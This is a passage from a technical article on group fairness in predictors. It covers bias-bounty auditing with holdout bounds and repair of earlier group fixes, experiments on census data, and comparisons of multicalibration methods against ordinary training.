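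Participants can adapt to earlier verdicts, so the proof has to prevent overfitting to the holdout sample. It uses the fact that participants learn only whether the organizer accepted each claim. There can be at most $2/\varepsilon$ accepted claims, because each one lowers the overall error. This limits the possible sequences of verdicts for $U$ submissions to about $U^{2/\varepsilon}$, and the union bound can cover every submission that any of these sequences could lead to. The required holdout sample is

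$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 95 percent confidence, this is about 5.5 million examples for 1,000 submissions and 9.1 million for a million submissions, so a thousandfold increase in submissions less than doubles the number of examples. Most of the examples are needed to protect against adaptive submissions. If participants had to hand in all 1,000 claims before seeing any verdict, about 136,000 examples would be enough.

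The test also favors large groups. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the threshold is 0.0375, so the organizer would reject a claim about a group with 3 percent of the population even if $h$ lowered the error on that group from 100 percent to zero.

### Keeping earlier repairs intact

A new line in the list can raise the error on an overlapping group that an earlier submission repaired. To correct this, the organizer keeps every earlier version of the predictor, because putting the earlier pair back at the front would not recover any later reductions in the group's error. After each accepted claim, the organizer tests each previously repaired group against all the earlier versions, as if someone had submitted them as better hypotheses. If one of them beats the new predictor by the usual threshold, the list goes back to using that version for the group's members.

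For example, suppose patients over 70 make up 20 percent of the population and an earlier version errs on 10 percent of them. An update for one clinic raises this to 18 percent. The mass-weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, which exceeds the threshold of 0.015 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$, so the organizer returns patients over 70 to the earlier version. This might harm the clinic's patients, so the organizer repeats the checks until no group needs a repair. The process ends because each repair also lowers the overall error and counts towards the limit of $2/\varepsilon$ updates.

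The resulting guarantee is approximate because a repaired group's error can rise above its lowest level in any earlier version, though by at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the group's mass. In the example, the error for patients over 70 can rise at most 0.1 above that level.

### What the bounty experiments found

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on US census data for four tasks: employment in New York, income in Oregon, health coverage in Texas and travel time in Florida. The datasets ranged from 21,918 to 196,966 people. The starting model was a decision tree with a single question, and the submissions were deeper trees, each trained on one of 11 groups defined by race, sex or age.

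Overall error and the error on every repaired group fell or stayed level in every round, and repairs were common. Before a group had its own repair, its error could still rise, as it did for Native people in Oregon after updates for two age groups. However, the same fifth of the data was used to choose which updates and repairs to accept and to compute the reported test errors, so the steady improvement was partly a result of that selection.

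In New York, changing the order of the groups changed which submissions passed. Between two orders, the final overall error differed by only 0.0004, but the error for Black people differed by 0.065. A group's result can thus depend on when someone submits that group.

An automatic search for groups and hypotheses, tested on income data from 13 states, usually stopped after two to five rounds. Its error on the 11 demographic groups was on average 0.018 higher than the one-by-one method's, although it was never given a list of these groups.

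The researchers also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams. The most successful teams combined their own ideas about groups with automated searches, rather than relying on algorithms alone. One of the best teams lowered the overall error from 28.0 to 16.7 percent with 15 updates. The first two updates, for men and for women, lowered it to 17.0 percent, and the other 13 removed only 0.3 percentage points more. Since these two groups cover everyone in the data, most of the gain came from replacing a weak model for the whole population. Some of that last 0.3 points may be chance, because the trial left out the protection against overfitting and showed the teams their holdout errors.

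### Whether ordinary training already comes close

If ordinary training already gives low excess error on every group, an audit will find little to repair. Most of the evidence on this concerns calibration, which is a different property from low excess error.

Minimizing loss should, in theory, produce good calibration. Suppose a model's scores are too high by $b$, on average, among members of a group who receive a particular score. Lowering their scores by $b$ reduces the squared loss by $b^2$ times their share of the population. So if such corrections would barely reduce a model's loss, its scores cannot be far off, on average, for a large share of the population. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this connection for neural networks. Hansen and colleagues caution that such proofs assume idealized training. The argument is also weak for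 small groups, because an average error of 0.1 for 1 percent of the population adds only 0.0001 to the loss.

Hansen and colleagues compared ordinary training with two multicalibration algorithms and with standard recalibration methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The groups included Black women and older people in census data, and online comments that mention Muslims. The table shows the largest calibration error on any group, with the best settings for each method.

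| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Newer game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Medical survey, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
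| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated on the groups too, and multicalibration improved the worst group by at most about 0.01 on most datasets. Mortgage applications were an exception, with gains of 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks. The paper's summary that multicalibration does not help simple neural networks on tabular data is therefore too strong. On text and images, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four.

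Correction also needs data that the developer could otherwise use for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, holding out 40 percent for correction gave the best calibration on the worst group, but lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points compared with holding out 10 percent. Reusing the training data for correction often made calibration worse.

The medical survey shows why calibration results cannot replace an audit of excess error. Applying the original multicalibration algorithm lowered the neural network's accuracy from 86.4 to 83.5 percent, close to the accuracy of about 83 percent from always predicting the more common outcome.

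Tax and colleagues report much larger gains from their method, which repeatedly trains an ensemble of decision trees on the features and the current prediction until the loss on validation data stops falling. Across many automatically generated groups, it reduced a measure of the statistical evidence for miscalibration on any group by an average of 56 percent on 11 datasets. On the groups from Hansen and colleagues' study, the average reduction was 54 percent, compared with 51 percent for a method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) that receives the groups as inputs.

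The two studies conflict less than these averages suggest. The starting model in the 11-dataset comparison was logistic regression, so a tree ensemble could improve it just by fitting the data better. The measure also grows with the size of the dataset, and the largest datasets had 3.2 million people. The reductions were only 3 and 4 percent on the two smallest datasets, the medical survey and the credit default data.

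Meta's production models are a harder test, because engineers had already tuned them. In live comparisons, the corrected version significantly outperformed the existing one for 24 of 27 models, all tree ensembles that already had a standard recalibration step. On another platform, the correction lowered the loss for 89 percent of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4 percent. These figures measure performance over all users, so they do not show how much any group gained.

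It may be possible to correct a predictor even without reliable outcome labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four tabular datasets, a collection of face images and the online comments, correction with weak labels, which carry only partial information about the outcome, could improve the calibration of models trained on clean labels. It was especially useful for models trained on weak labels, which were initially less well calibrated.

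The evidence on language models is limited. The largest model that Hansen and colleagues tested had 90 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the tasks were yes-or-no classifications of short texts. They also mention a study by Detommaso and colleagues that used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence scores, but that study did not focus on protected groups. None of these results shows whether a large language model has low excess error on particular groups of users.

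Deng and Hsu's comparison on census data is the most direct evidence on excess error itself, and it found that correction often made almost no difference for flexible models. A developer can therefore reasonably start with a well-tuned flexible model, audit it, and add corrections only for groups where a challenger is clearly better.
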